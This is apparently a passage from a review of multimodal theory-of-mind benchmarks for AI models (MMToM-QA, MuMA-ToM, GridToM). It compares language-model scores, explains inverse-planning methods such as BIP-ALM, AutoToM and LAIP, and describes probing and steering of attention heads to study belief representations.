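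The larger versions of InstructBLIP, LLaMA 2 and Video-LLaMA 2 did no better than chance. Given video and text, InstructBLIP scored 50.8% with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 46.7% with 13 billion. On text, LLaMA 2 scored 50.3% in its smaller version and 48.5% in its larger one. Video-LLaMA 2 improved from 18.2% to 40.2% with size, but was still below chance. These comparisons cover only a small range of sizes, so they can't show how well much larger models would do.

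Finally, Jin and colleagues finetuned Video-LLaMA 2, training it further on 7,088 examples made from the benchmark's training videos. Its score rose from 40.2% to 47.5% with video and text, and from 46.0% to 50.2% with video alone. The examples taught it to describe a home or list a person's actions, but none covered what the person wanted or believed. Training in description wasn't enough for this model to infer beliefs and goals, but the experiment didn't test whether it could learn to do so from examples of those inferences.

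### Later models, with the video turned into text

In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested seven later models on MMToM-QA. Three of them, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The scores are in percent.

| Model | Belief | Goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.3 | 36.3 | 43.8 |
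| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.7 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 57.0 | 44.7 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0 | 36.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 73.3 | 34.7 | 54.0 |
| o3-mini-high | 88.7 | 40.7 | 64.7 |

Zhang and colleagues used a method from Jin and colleagues to combine the video and the description into a single text, and gave all of these models the same text instead of the video.

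The method first turns the video frames into scene graphs, which are symbolic lists of the objects in a scene and their relations. A scene graph might record that an apple is inside the fridge, that a person is close to the microwave, or that a cabinet is open. GPT-4 converts the written description into statements of the same kind. The method then merges the two lists and matches the actions in the text to the corresponding parts of the video. If the two sources disagree, it keeps the statement from the text, because the information from the video is more likely to be wrong.

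In the original MMToM-QA experiments, the simulator supplied the position of the person's body and labels showing which parts of each image belonged to which object, so this conversion didn't have to recognise objects by their appearance. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could therefore start from facts about the scene that another program had already extracted. Their scores measure how well they reason about those facts, not whether they could have got them by watching.

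When GPT-4o didn't have to interpret video, it scored 44.0%, almost the same as GPT-4V with eight frames and the description, with a similar split between belief and goal questions. Comparing two different models is only a rough test, but the result is more evidence that the small number of frames was not the main problem.

The reasoning models did improve on beliefs. A model that always answered from the actual contents of the container could score at most 67% across all the belief questions. o3-mini-high scored 88.7%. With 100 questions of each type, it must have answered at least 66% of the false-belief questions correctly to reach that average, compared with GPT-4's 12%. Its belief score is close to the 91.0% that people scored from the description alone.

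Goal inference didn't improve in the same way. All seven models scored below 50%, and six scored below the range of about 44% to 56% that guessing on 300 questions would usually produce. Zhang and colleagues don't separate the four types of goal question, so it is unclear which ones caused the low scores. Type 2.3 is a plausible candidate, because a model that got all of those questions wrong and guessed on the other three types would score 37.5%, close to most of the scores in the table.

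The conversion to text may explain some of the difficulty with goals. Scene graphs of this kind record which objects are inside or close to others, but not which direction a person is walking, and type 2.4 questions often depend on that direction. But the conversion alone can't explain scores this low, because *AutoToM*'s inverse-planning method, which uses GPT-4o, scored 69.3% on the goal questions from the same text.

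These scores date from June 2025 and appear to be the latest for general-purpose models answering MMToM-QA on their own. Higher scores have since appeared for methods built around a model. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a method called PDDL-Mind at 88.3% in April 2026 on its page *Theory of Mind Question Answering on MMToM-QA*. PDDL-Mind also uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Wizwand's *theory of mind reasoning*, a broader listing from around June 2026, shows an overall score of 98.5% for a method called UserHarness, but doesn't include which model it uses or what input it received.

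The April listing also gives a human score of 82.5%, from participants who had only the written description. PDDL-Mind looks better than people by that measure, but people who also had the video scored 93.0%. If PDDL-Mind used the combined text, as *AutoToM* did, neither human score is an exact comparison, because nobody has reported how people do when they read the combined text instead of watching the video.

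It is therefore unknown how general-purpose models from 2026 would do on MMToM-QA, and the older scores are a poor guide. On a different theory-of-mind test, which gives credit only if a model answers every version of a question correctly, GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all now score above 60%, while people score 87.5%.

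## Answering by inverse planning

Jin and colleagues also built their own method for MMToM-QA. It estimates how likely the person's actions would be if each of the two options were true, then chooses the option that makes them more likely, rather than asking a language model for the answer. This is called inverse planning because it reverses the work of a planner, which uses a goal and some beliefs to decide what to do. It infers the goals and beliefs that would explain what someone did, assuming that the person is roughly rational.

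Inverse planning began as a theory of how people understand each other. In 2011, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested it on a simulated person walking among food trucks, some of them out of sight. Human volunteers and an inverse-planning program both judged which food the person preferred and whether the person expected a hidden truck to be there. The program's judgements closely matched the volunteers', as Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) recount in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. The method has always been hard to scale, because a program that considers every possible goal, belief and action soon has too much to compute.

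Jin and colleagues call their method BIP-ALM, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models. "Bayesian" means the method weighs each explanation by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the evidence. The language model speeds this up by estimating how likely someone with a given goal and belief is to take a given action.

### Turning the scene into facts

BIP-ALM first combines the video and the written description into one symbolic record, using a conversion that Zhang and colleagues later reused. For each frame, it uses the image and each visible point's distance from the camera to place the points in three-dimensional space. It then draws a box around each object and builds the scene graph from these boxes. It uses changes in the size of a container's box to determine whether the container is open or closed.

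The simulator supplies the true object labels and body positions, so the published scores show how well BIP-ALM reasons when its perception is nearly perfect. Jin and colleagues say they plan to try the method with ordinary computer-vision software, which makes mistakes.

GPT-4 separates the text into the description of the apartment, the person's actions and the question, then rewrites each part in symbolic form. For example, a sentence saying that an apple is in the fridge becomes the predicate In(apple, fridge). The question becomes two hypotheses, each pairing an object the person wants with a belief about where it is. One worked example in the prompts contains an error. Mark starts in the bathroom in the original text but in the bedroom in the converted version. This probably did little harm, because the starting room rarely affects an answer.

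BIP-ALM merges the two sets of facts, keeping the text's version where they conflict. It then divides the video into intervals, one for each action, and uses these as the time steps of the analysis. In Emily's case, the merged record would show both the cupcake in the microwave and her walk past the wine glass.

BIP-ALM tracks the person's beliefs separately from this record of the apartment. For each object, BIP-ALM keeps a list of the places where the person might still expect to find it. At first, the list includes every place, and all are equally likely. BIP-ALM then removes places as the person sees what is in them, much as the planner does for the simulated person. Emily's list for the wine glass on the table shrinks to the table alone.

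The lists given to the language model omit the probabilities, so a person who is almost sure the wine is in the fridge would have the same list as a person who thinks it might be there. The equal starting probabilities also leave out what people know about homes, such as that salmon is more likely to be in a fridge than in a cabinet.

### The formula

Suppose the person has taken t actions. BIP-ALM's starting point is this formula:

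P(g, bₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(b₀) × ∏ₖ [ π(aₖ | g, bₖ) × P(bₖ | bₖ₋₁, sₖ) ]

The left side is the posterior, the probability that the person has goal g and current belief bₜ, given the states of the apartment s₁ to sₜ and the actions a₁ to aₜ. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the right side gives the relative weight of each explanation. P(g) and P(b₀) are the probabilities of the person's goal and initial belief before anyone has seen her act. ∏ₖ multiplies together the terms in brackets for every step k from 1 to t.

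There are two terms for each step. The first, π(aₖ | g, bₖ), is the probability that someone with goal g and belief bₖ would take action aₖ. The rule that assigns these probabilities, π, is called a policy. The second, P(bₖ | bₖ₋₁, sₖ), is the probability that the person holds belief bₖ, given her previous belief bₖ₋₁ and what she can see when the apartment is in state sₖ. (The paper's version of the formula lists the actions on the left only up to step t − 1, although the right side includes step t. This looks like a slip, since the next formula uses all t actions.)

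An MMToM-QA question offers only two explanations, so BIP-ALM needs only the ratio of their probabilities. If the rival explanation has goal g′ and belief b′ₜ, and s and a stand for all the states and actions, the ratio is:

P(g, bₜ | s, a) / P(g′, b′ₜ | s, a) = [π(aₜ | g, bₜ) / π(aₜ | g′, b′ₜ)] × [P(bₜ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ) / P(b′ₜ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)] × ∏ₖ [π(aₖ | g, b̂ₖ) / π(aₖ | g′, b̂ₖ)]

Here ∏ₖ covers only the earlier steps, from 1 to t − 1. The hat on b̂ₖ marks a belief that BIP-ALM has estimated from its lists, because the question includes only what the person believes now. The starting probabilities cancel because both explanations start out equally likely. If the ratio is above 1, the first explanation is more likely.

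In a belief question, the two options share the same goal, so the product over earlier steps cancels out. The person's earlier actions matter only for what they let her see. In a goal question, every action affects how likely each option is. If Emily wants a wine glass and has seen one on the table, her walk past the table is improbable, and so is each step she takes towards a cabinet.

The policy takes the most computation, because calculating it exactly would mean running a planner for every explanation at every step. BIP-ALM instead gives a language model a short prompt with the goal, the state of the apartment and the list of places where the person thinks the object could be. The prompt ends with the word "action", and BIP-ALM reads the probability that the language model assigns to the action the person took.

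Jin and colleagues finetuned two small language models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion, on 20,000 examples from the 1,000 training videos. Each example gave the true state, goal and belief at one moment, and the models learned to predict the simulated person's next action from these. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

### Elizabeth's microwave and Karen's oven

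BIP-ALM correctly answered the question about Elizabeth that GPT-4 got wrong. Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that doesn't contain one. BIP-ALM estimated that she was 1.82 times as likely to open the microwave if she thought it held a water glass as if she thought it didn't.

If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, a ratio of 1.82 gives a probability of 1.82 / (1 + 1.82), or about 0.65. That is a weak conclusion, given that someone who wants a water glass and thinks there is none in the microwave has hardly any reason to open it. MMToM-QA still counts the answer as fully correct, as it would if the probability were 0.99. Its accuracy scores therefore don't show whether a method is as confident as it should be.

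In another example, Karen opens an oven containing a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. BIP-ALM had to judge whether she was trying to get a salmon or a plate. Opening the oven counted slightly in favour of the plate, but closing it counted against the plate, since she could have picked it up. Over the two steps, the ratio was 1.32 in favour of the salmon, or a probability of about 0.57. BIP-ALM was right again, but its confidence was only a little above chance.

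### How BIP-ALM represents "she thinks it isn't there"

To answer a belief question, BIP-ALM compares a belief with its opposite. To test whether Elizabeth thinks there is no water glass in the microwave, BIP-ALM removes the microwave from her list of possible places and uses the language model to estimate how likely she is to open it. The opposite belief is harder to express, because the microwave is already on the list along with every other place she hasn't checked.

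BIP-ALM avoids this problem by removing other places instead. It removes one cabinet from the list but keeps the microwave, and measures how likely she is to open the microwave. It repeats this for each of the other places. If removing the microwave lowers the probability of her action more than removing any other place does, BIP-ALM infers that she thinks the glass could be in the microwave.

Charles passed the fridge and is heading for the dishwasher, so removing the dishwasher should weaken the explanation of his latest action the most. BIP-ALM then answers that he doesn't think the salmon is in the fridge. In effect, the answer is yes when the question names the container that best explains the person's latest action, and no otherwise.

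That closely matches the design of the belief questions. In types 1.1 and 1.2, the person is about to open the container in the question, and the answer is always yes. In type 1.3, the person has passed it by, and the answer is always no. A program that only checked whether the person was about to open the container could get all 300 belief questions right. BIP-ALM reaches its answers in a more principled way, but a high belief score does not show that this was necessary.

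### What BIP-ALM scored

The table compares BIP-ALM's accuracy, in percent, with and without finetuning, and adds the human scores.

| | Video and text | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, finetuned | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, not finetuned | 59.7 | 60.5 | 52.7 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, finetuned | 75.3 | 71.7 | 59.7 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, not finetuned | 65.3 | 61.0 | 54.2 |
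| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |

With both video and text, BIP-ALM scored far above GPT-4V's 44.0%, but it could use every frame with the objects already labelled, while GPT-4V had to interpret eight ordinary frames. The text-only condition is a fairer comparison because it involves no vision. LLaMA 2 scored 50.3% when it answered directly from the description, 60.5% as part of BIP-ALM without finetuning, and 70.5% with it. Inverse planning and finetuning each added about ten points, although some of the first gain may come from using GPT-4 to convert the text.

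Finetuning helped most on questions about people who look in a container and leave what they find. When BIP-ALM had both sources, finetuning raised LLaMA 2's accuracy on these type 2.3 questions from 29% to 72%, but accuracy on type 1.3 questions fell from 96% to 85%.

BIP-ALM still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones. With LLaMA 2 and both sources, it answered 88% of the true-belief questions correctly and 68% of the false-belief questions. People did equally well on the two types. The procedure for belief questions should give the same answer whatever is in the container, so the actual contents must be influencing the estimates.

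This probably comes from the prompt, which describes the real state of the apartment, including things the person hasn't seen. Jin and colleagues explain that when Karen was searching, the language model at first judged her more likely to open the oven if she wanted a plate, because there was a plate inside. She couldn't have known that unless she had already looked there. This is a milder form of the confusion between belief and reality that the researchers found in GPT-4. GPT-J had a 21-point gap between true and false beliefs both before and after finetuning, so training on the benchmark's videos isn't the only cause of the confusion.

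BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 got 80% of type 2.4 questions right, its best result on any type of goal question. This is unexpected because the scene graphs don't record which way a person is walking, and Jin and colleagues list these questions among the method's weak points. Many of the questions must therefore be answerable without knowing the direction, either by elimination, as with William's wine glass, or from which objects the person is near.

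### Choosing the model of the person automatically

BIP-ALM can only handle the kind of problem it was designed for. Its designers decided in advance that a person has one goal and beliefs about where objects are, and they wrote the rules for updating those beliefs by hand. *AutoToM*, which supplied the later scores for general-purpose models, also presents a method of the same name that automates these decisions. The method uses GPT-4o throughout and needs no finetuning.

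AutoToM first lists the scene's states, actions and any speech in order. It then proposes the simplest model of the person that could answer the question, using only the latest time step. For a question about Mary's goal, the first model might include her goal but not her beliefs, as if she knew where everything was. GPT-4o suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as two objects she might want, and discards the implausible ones. It also estimates the individual probabilities, such as how likely Mary is to close the cabinet if she wants chips. AutoToM then calculates the answer from these probabilities.

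AutoToM next decides whether the model is good enough. It gives a model M of the person a score, called its utility, for answering a question q:

U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α|M|

X stands for the observed states, actions and speech, and P(q | X) is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. |M| is the number of hidden mental variables in the model, and α is a positive number that sets the penalty for each one. A useful model therefore gives a confident answer with few variables.

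Elizabeth's case shows how the first part works. A 65% to 35% split has an entropy of about 0.94 bits, almost as uncertain as a coin toss, while a 95% to 5% split has about 0.29 bits. If the utility is too low, AutoToM tries adding a variable, such as what the person believes or has seen, and keeps the addition that raises the utility most. If that doesn't help enough, it includes an earlier time step and tries again. It stops when the utility passes a threshold or no longer improves much.

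In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA, while GPT-4o answering on its own scored 44.0%. AutoToM also used GPT-4o and received the same combined text, so this comparison is the cleanest evidence that inverse planning itself helps. AutoToM scored slightly below BIP-ALM's 76.7%, but on a later test about two people it scored 81.4% and BIP-ALM scored 33.9%.

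AutoToM's score on MMToM-QA rose to 79.8% when the researchers specified the model of the person by hand instead of having AutoToM choose it automatically. A variant that always assumed a POMDP, the model used to generate the videos, also did well on MMToM-QA but did poorly on other tests and used much more computation. Including every time step lowered accuracy across the tests, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to distracting information.

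The utility formula is defined to reward certainty, whether or not the answer is correct. If GPT-4o's estimates of how people behave are badly wrong, a simple model can assign high probability to an incorrect answer, and AutoToM will stop before it adds the belief that would have corrected the mistake.

### LAIP and the restaurants

Gelpí and colleagues propose a related method, LLM-Augmented Inverse Planning (LAIP). A language model suggests explanations for a person's behavior and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each one. After the person acts, LAIP updates the probability of each explanation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

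One experiment with LAIP adapts the food-truck study. A simulated person walks through three rooms, sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, turns back and eats at the Chinese one, although the Mexican one is also open. The best explanation is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Out of 20 possible explanations, LAIP with GPT-4o gave this one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it only 1.2% when asked directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person made the same journey, LAIP gave this explanation a probability of only 0.3%. That is correct, because someone who preferred Japanese food would have stayed.

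The researchers also tried letting the language model do the final calculation. With GPT-4o, this worked about as well as ordinary arithmetic, but it worsened the results of some smaller models. This suggests that inverse planning helps partly because the language model doesn't have to do the mathematics.

Gelpí and colleagues then tested LAIP with GPT-4 on the 300 goal questions in MMToM-QA. It scored 67.5%, about twice the 34.0% that GPT-4 scored alone. On type 2.3, where GPT-4 had scored 2.7%, LAIP scored 80.4%. The improvement makes sense because LAIP has to consider how likely someone who wants a bag of chips would be to find one and shut the cabinet. On type 2.2, where the question states what the person doesn't believe, LAIP scored only 46.6%, barely better than GPT-4 alone.

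The comparison includes a human score of 74.0% and a BIP-ALM score of 61.7%, both from the text-only condition. Against those scores, LAIP looks close to people and better than BIP-ALM. When the video was also provided, people scored 88.5% on the goal questions and the best version of BIP-ALM scored 73.3%.

### Using a small model to steer a large one

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) keep BIP-ALM's formulas but replace its small language model with a much larger one. They argue that small models fail to follow long plans. In their tests of planning in a household simulator, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 became less accurate as the number of steps grew, while the 405-billion-parameter version remained accurate.

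Finetuning a model of that size takes a lot of compute, so they finetune a small model and transfer the effect to the large one. For each possible action, they multiply the large model's probability by the ratio of the small model's probability after finetuning to its probability before. They then rescale the results to add up to 1. For example, if finetuning raises the small model's probability for opening the fridge from 10% to 30%, they triple the large model's probability for that action before rescaling. This shifts the large model's predictions towards what the small model learned while keeping the large model's general knowledge.

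This planner scored 81.3% with video and text, 4.6 points above BIP-ALM. Without special training, the Llama 3.1 models scored 65.2%, 66.6% and 69.4%, from smallest to largest. Making the model about 50 times larger alone added 4.2 points, while finetuning had added 17 points to LLaMA 2 in BIP-ALM.

### Do these methods only recover the program behind the videos?

The large effect of finetuning supports a serious objection that BIP-ALM could be a fast imitation of the procedure that produced the answers, and that its score might be weak evidence of understanding people. The same planner generated the training and test videos, so the finetuned models learned to predict the program whose goals and beliefs they are then asked to infer. The answer key comes from the ideal observer, which also does inverse planning and uses that planner.

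AutoToM and LAIP partly answer this objection. Neither was finetuned on the videos, and both rely on a general-purpose language model's estimates of what a person would do. AutoToM still scored within about a point of BIP-ALM, so a method can do well without learning how the planner behaves. But all these methods, like the answer key, depend on the broader assumption that people look where they think the object might be. The assumption isn't arbitrary, since people shown the videos and descriptions agreed with the key 93% of the time and so seem to share it.

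The smaller test, with human-controlled characters in new apartments, addresses the objection more directly. If BIP-ALM depended on peculiarities of the planner, its accuracy should have fallen. With LLaMA 2, it scored 77.0%, almost the same as on the main test, and with GPT-J it scored 76.6%. GPT-4V scored 48.9%. With only 120 questions, each score could be off by about eight points, but that is far too little to explain BIP-ALM's lead over GPT-4V.

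This shows that what BIP-ALM learned from simulated searches carries over to at least some human searches, but the method may not work on people going about their lives. The participants had assigned goals, so they had a reason to search efficiently and none to browse, change their minds or do two things at once. Three participants are also too few to cover much of the variety in how people search.

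The questions limit the reply further because they come from the same generator, which needs an explanation that fits the person's behaviour according to the planner. If no sensible search would explain what a participant did, the generator might have no explanation to use as the right answer, and so produce no question about that moment. The test may therefore leave out the behaviour that least fits the assumption of rational search.

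## Tests that control what the video and the text each reveal

When a model has both the video and the description, a correct answer to an MMToM-QA question doesn't show which of them supplied the crucial fact. In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on MMToM-QA, attribute this to overlap, saying that the video and the description each cover the whole activity and the whole home. That slightly overstates the overlap, because the description leaves out moments such as Charles passing the fridge. But those gaps are unplanned and vary from question to question. MuMA-ToM deliberately divides the information between the video and the text.

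### Two people, with part of the story in each channel

Each MuMA-ToM video shows two people in a simulated home. One may be trying to help or hinder the other, or may be doing something unrelated. The benchmark has 225 of these interactions and 900 questions, each with three options, so random guessing would score 33%.

In 150 of the interactions, the two people talk, and the text contains only their conversation while the video shows what they do. In the other 75, nobody speaks, and the text describes one person's actions while the video shows the other's.

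In one example, Kevin asks where the magazine might be, and Jessica says she found one in the bedroom cabinet. The video shows no magazine there. The model has to decide whether Jessica was trying to help Kevin, hinder him, or neither, assuming that she knows what is in the cabinet. The correct answer is that she was trying to hinder him, but someone who read only the conversation would probably think she was being helpful.

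The question has to include the assumption about what Jessica knows, because otherwise she might have made an honest mistake. Shi and colleagues treat three things as unknown: what a person believes about the home, whether she wants to help or hinder, and what she thinks the other person wants. Each question states or implies two of these and asks about the third.

The video and the text overlap, because the videos display the conversation as captions and someone with only the video can still read it. Some questions can also be answered from the conversation alone. In one, John asks Mary where the beer is, she says it is on the coffee table, and the video shows him finding it there. The question is where Mary is least likely to think the beer is if she has been trying to hinder John. The answer is the coffee table, because someone trying to mislead John wouldn't send him where she thought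 the beer was. What John finds shows whether Mary's belief was true, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Text-only and video-only conditions would have shown how common such questions are, but Shi and colleagues report neither.

### Scores on MuMA-ToM

Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions, with three people per question. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of three general-purpose models from 2024 and two inverse-planning methods.

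| | Overall | Belief | Help or hinder | Belief about the other's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| LIMP | 76.6 | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| BIP-ALM | 33.9 | 41.2 | 34.1 | 30.6 |

The general-purpose models had particular trouble recognizing when one person was hindering another. In one scene, Jessica sends Michael to a fridge that she knows has no beer in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified her as trying to help, because she had answered his question.

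LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) is Shi and colleagues' own method. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video, and GPT-4o combines the list with the text. If Gemini can't identify an object someone picked up, GPT-4o fills it in from the context, which raised the accuracy of the listed actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o then estimates, for each answer option, how likely a person with the beliefs and intentions it describes would be to do and say what this person did. For example, someone who has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder the other person is unlikely to say that the potato is there.

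Without the inverse-planning step, LIMP scored 55.3%. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% even when the researchers gave it the true list of actions, so misreading the video wasn't the main reason for its low score. Mistakes in perception can still lead to wrong answers. In one case, Sarah sent Michael to a bathroom cabinet that had no wine in it. Gemini reported that he took wine from it, so LIMP mistook her lie for help. In MMToM-QA, the written description might have corrected this error, but here only the video shows what Michael found.

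AutoToM, which chooses its model of the people automatically, did better than LIMP. Zhang and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that AutoToM scored 81.4%, while GPT-4o scored 63.6% from the same combined text.

BIP-ALM's 33.9% is about the level of guessing, and far below the 76.7% it scored on MMToM-QA. It scored this low even though Shi and colleagues gave it a full written description of each interaction. BIP-ALM has no way to represent a wish to hinder someone, or a belief about what someone else wants. It can test the hypothesis that Jessica is looking for a magazine, but not that she is trying to keep Kevin from finding one.

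BIP-ALM's small language model, finetuned on videos of people searching alone, may also have contributed to the fall. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in LIMP with the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B, LIMP scored 33.0%, even though it represents helping and hindering. BIP-ALM's success with one person didn't carry over to two, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its one-person design from that of its small language model.

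### A door that decides what a character sees

Dividing the story between video and text doesn't make clear what the characters can see. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can tell from an MMToM-QA video whether the person noticed an object. They built a test called GridToM, in which each character's view depends on whether a door is open.

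GridToM replaces the furnished home with a floor plan seen from above, a 10-by-7 grid with a corridor and three coloured rooms. The two characters are coloured triangles. In one story, the white character goes into the red room and closes the door while the yellow character watches from the corridor. Yellow then goes into the green room. While yellow is there, white moves from the red room to the purple one and closes the door. The model must then say which room yellow thinks white is in.

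The answer depends on whether yellow closed the green door. If yellow left it open, yellow saw white move and correctly believes that white is in the purple room. If yellow closed it, yellow missed the move and falsely believes that white is still in the red room. This is the Sally-Anne test with white in place of the marble.

Li and colleagues made an open-door and a closed-door version of 648 stories, for a total of 1,296 videos of about 40 frames each. They varied the floor plan, where the characters start and the order in which the characters visit the rooms. They also rendered each video from each character's point of view, masking whatever is behind a closed door. The models received the full view from above, so they had to infer what the yellow character had missed. Li and colleagues used the characters' own views in a later experiment on what happens inside the models.

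Each GridToM video comes with a written account of the whole story, which states whether the yellow character can see what happens outside the green room. A model can therefore answer from the text alone, without inferring from the door what yellow saw. GridToM controls what the characters see, but unlike MuMA-ToM, it doesn't divide the evidence between video and text.

### Why a model has to get both versions right

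A model that ignores the door will give the same answer to both versions of a story. Since the correct answers differ, it will get one right and one wrong, for an average of 50%. Li and colleagues therefore also report a joint score, the percentage of stories for which a model answers both versions correctly.

They tested the models on 500 of the 648 stories, using seven frames from each video. The next table shows the results with both video and text, in percent. The last column is the product of the open-door and closed-door scores, which is the joint score to expect if getting one version right made a model no more or less likely to get the other right.

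| | Open door | Closed door | Both right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4 | 43.8 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 | 25.8 |

LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions right in only four of the 500 stories, although its scores of 53.2% and 42.8% on the two versions are close to what guessing would produce. Tossing a coin for every question would get both right in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the stories. If the model's answers to the two versions were independent, its actual scores would give 0.532 × 0.428 = 0.228, or about 114 stories.

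Subtracting the joint score from the other two shows that LLaVA-Next-Video got only the open-door version right in 52.4% of the stories and only the closed-door version right in 42.0%. Exactly one answer was therefore correct in 94.4% of the stories, as would happen if the model gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed. It may have chosen rooms by their colour or by the order of the options, but the scores don't show which.

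GPT-4o, by contrast, got every closed-door story right and nearly every open-door story wrong, so it almost always named the room where white had been at first. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only false beliefs. The open-door score already shows this problem, so the joint score adds nothing for GPT-4o. The joint score is most useful for a model like LLaVA-Next-Video, whose separate scores are both near 50%.

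Li and colleagues suspect that models such as GPT-4o have learned the usual pattern of false-belief tests and apply it where it doesn't fit. The errors resemble those on Ullman's transparent-container stories, where the character can also see clearly but the model answers as if they couldn't. GPT-4o scored only 14.2% on open-door stories when given the text alone, so poor vision can't fully explain the errors. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. But Doubao-1.5-Pro, a text model, got both versions of every story right, so the text contains enough information to answer correctly.

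### What else could cause the errors

People who had only the video also made mistakes on open-door stories, with 84.6% accuracy compared with 99.8% on closed-door stories. The researchers had explained that closed doors block a character's view, but GridToM also assumes that a character in a room with an open door can see everything outside it, which isn't true of real rooms. Some participants probably judged, reasonably, that yellow couldn't have seen where white went. The written account removes this doubt, and people who had both the video and the text made almost no errors. The human scores come from 12 people, who each answered questions on 100 of the stories.

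Some models didn't follow the basic events either. Li and colleagues asked what colours the characters were and which room each one had entered. People got 99.9% of these questions right, GPT-4o 75.9% and LLaVA-Next-Video 37.4%. DeepSeek-VL2-small got 5.9%, mostly because 89.9% of its responses were unusable. A model that can't say which room white entered is unlikely to work out where yellow thinks white is. LLaVA-Next-Video's joint score of 0.8% shows that it didn't take account of the door, but this may be due more to poor understanding of the scene than to poor reasoning about beliefs.

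GridToM also includes second-order questions, about what white thinks yellow believes. With video and text, people got both versions of a question right 99.8% of the time, while the best model scored 17.1%. One published pair of these questions has an answer key that looks reversed. In the open-door version, white sees that yellow's door is open before moving to the purple room, yet the keyed answer is that white thinks yellow expects to find white in the red room. The error is probably limited to the printed example, because human scores would be near zero if it affected the whole test.

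### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model might encode what yellow saw and still answer incorrectly, perhaps because it misinterpreted the question. Li and colleagues therefore examined the internal activity of LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Both models consist of a stack of layers, each containing many attention heads, which select and combine information from different parts of the input. Each head outputs a list of numbers.

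The researchers trained a probe for each head. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some fact about the input from a model's internal numbers. Here it takes this form:

f = 1 / (1 + e^−(xθ + b))

In this formula, x is the head's output, θ is a list of weights and b is a constant. f is the estimated probability that the input belongs to the "correct" group, such as a story followed by a correct statement of yellow's belief. Training adjusts θ and b to make these estimates as accurate as possible. The weights also define a direction, and moving x along it raises f.

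Li and colleagues trained the probes on three-quarters of the 148 stories outside the test and checked them on the rest. Probes on many heads in the middle and later layers separated the two groups well, while probes on heads in the earliest layers did not. The researchers conclude that the models form internal representations of what different characters believe. They found similar heads when they probed LLaVA-Next-Video with belief questions from MMToM-QA.

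In both comparisons, a probe could succeed even if the head carries no information about what yellow believes. The open-door comparison is between correct and incorrect statements about yellow's belief. That belief is true in these stories, so "white is in the purple room" is correct both as a belief and as a fact, and a probe could succeed by detecting whether the statement matches the scene. The closed-door comparison is between yellow's own view and the full view from above. Only one of the two videos has a masked area, so a probe could succeed by detecting the mask.

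Even a perfect probe for belief would show only that a head's output contains the information, not that the information affects the model's answers. LLaVA-Next-Video may contain information it doesn't use, since probes on its heads did well but its answers hardly depended on the door. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answers change.

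### Changing the activity of the heads

Li and colleagues did this by selecting the heads whose probes were most accurate and altering their outputs as the model answered. They replaced each selected head's output x with

x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction the probe found, σ measures how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The push doesn't change the model's weights, so it requires no further training. If it is too strong, the model stops giving usable answers.

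With video and text, the intervention raised LLaVA-Next-Video's score from 53.2% to 63.8% on open-door stories and from 42.8% to 51.6% on closed-door stories. Its joint score rose from 0.8% to 22.0%. Pushing the heads towards the full view from above helped less than pushing them towards yellow's view.

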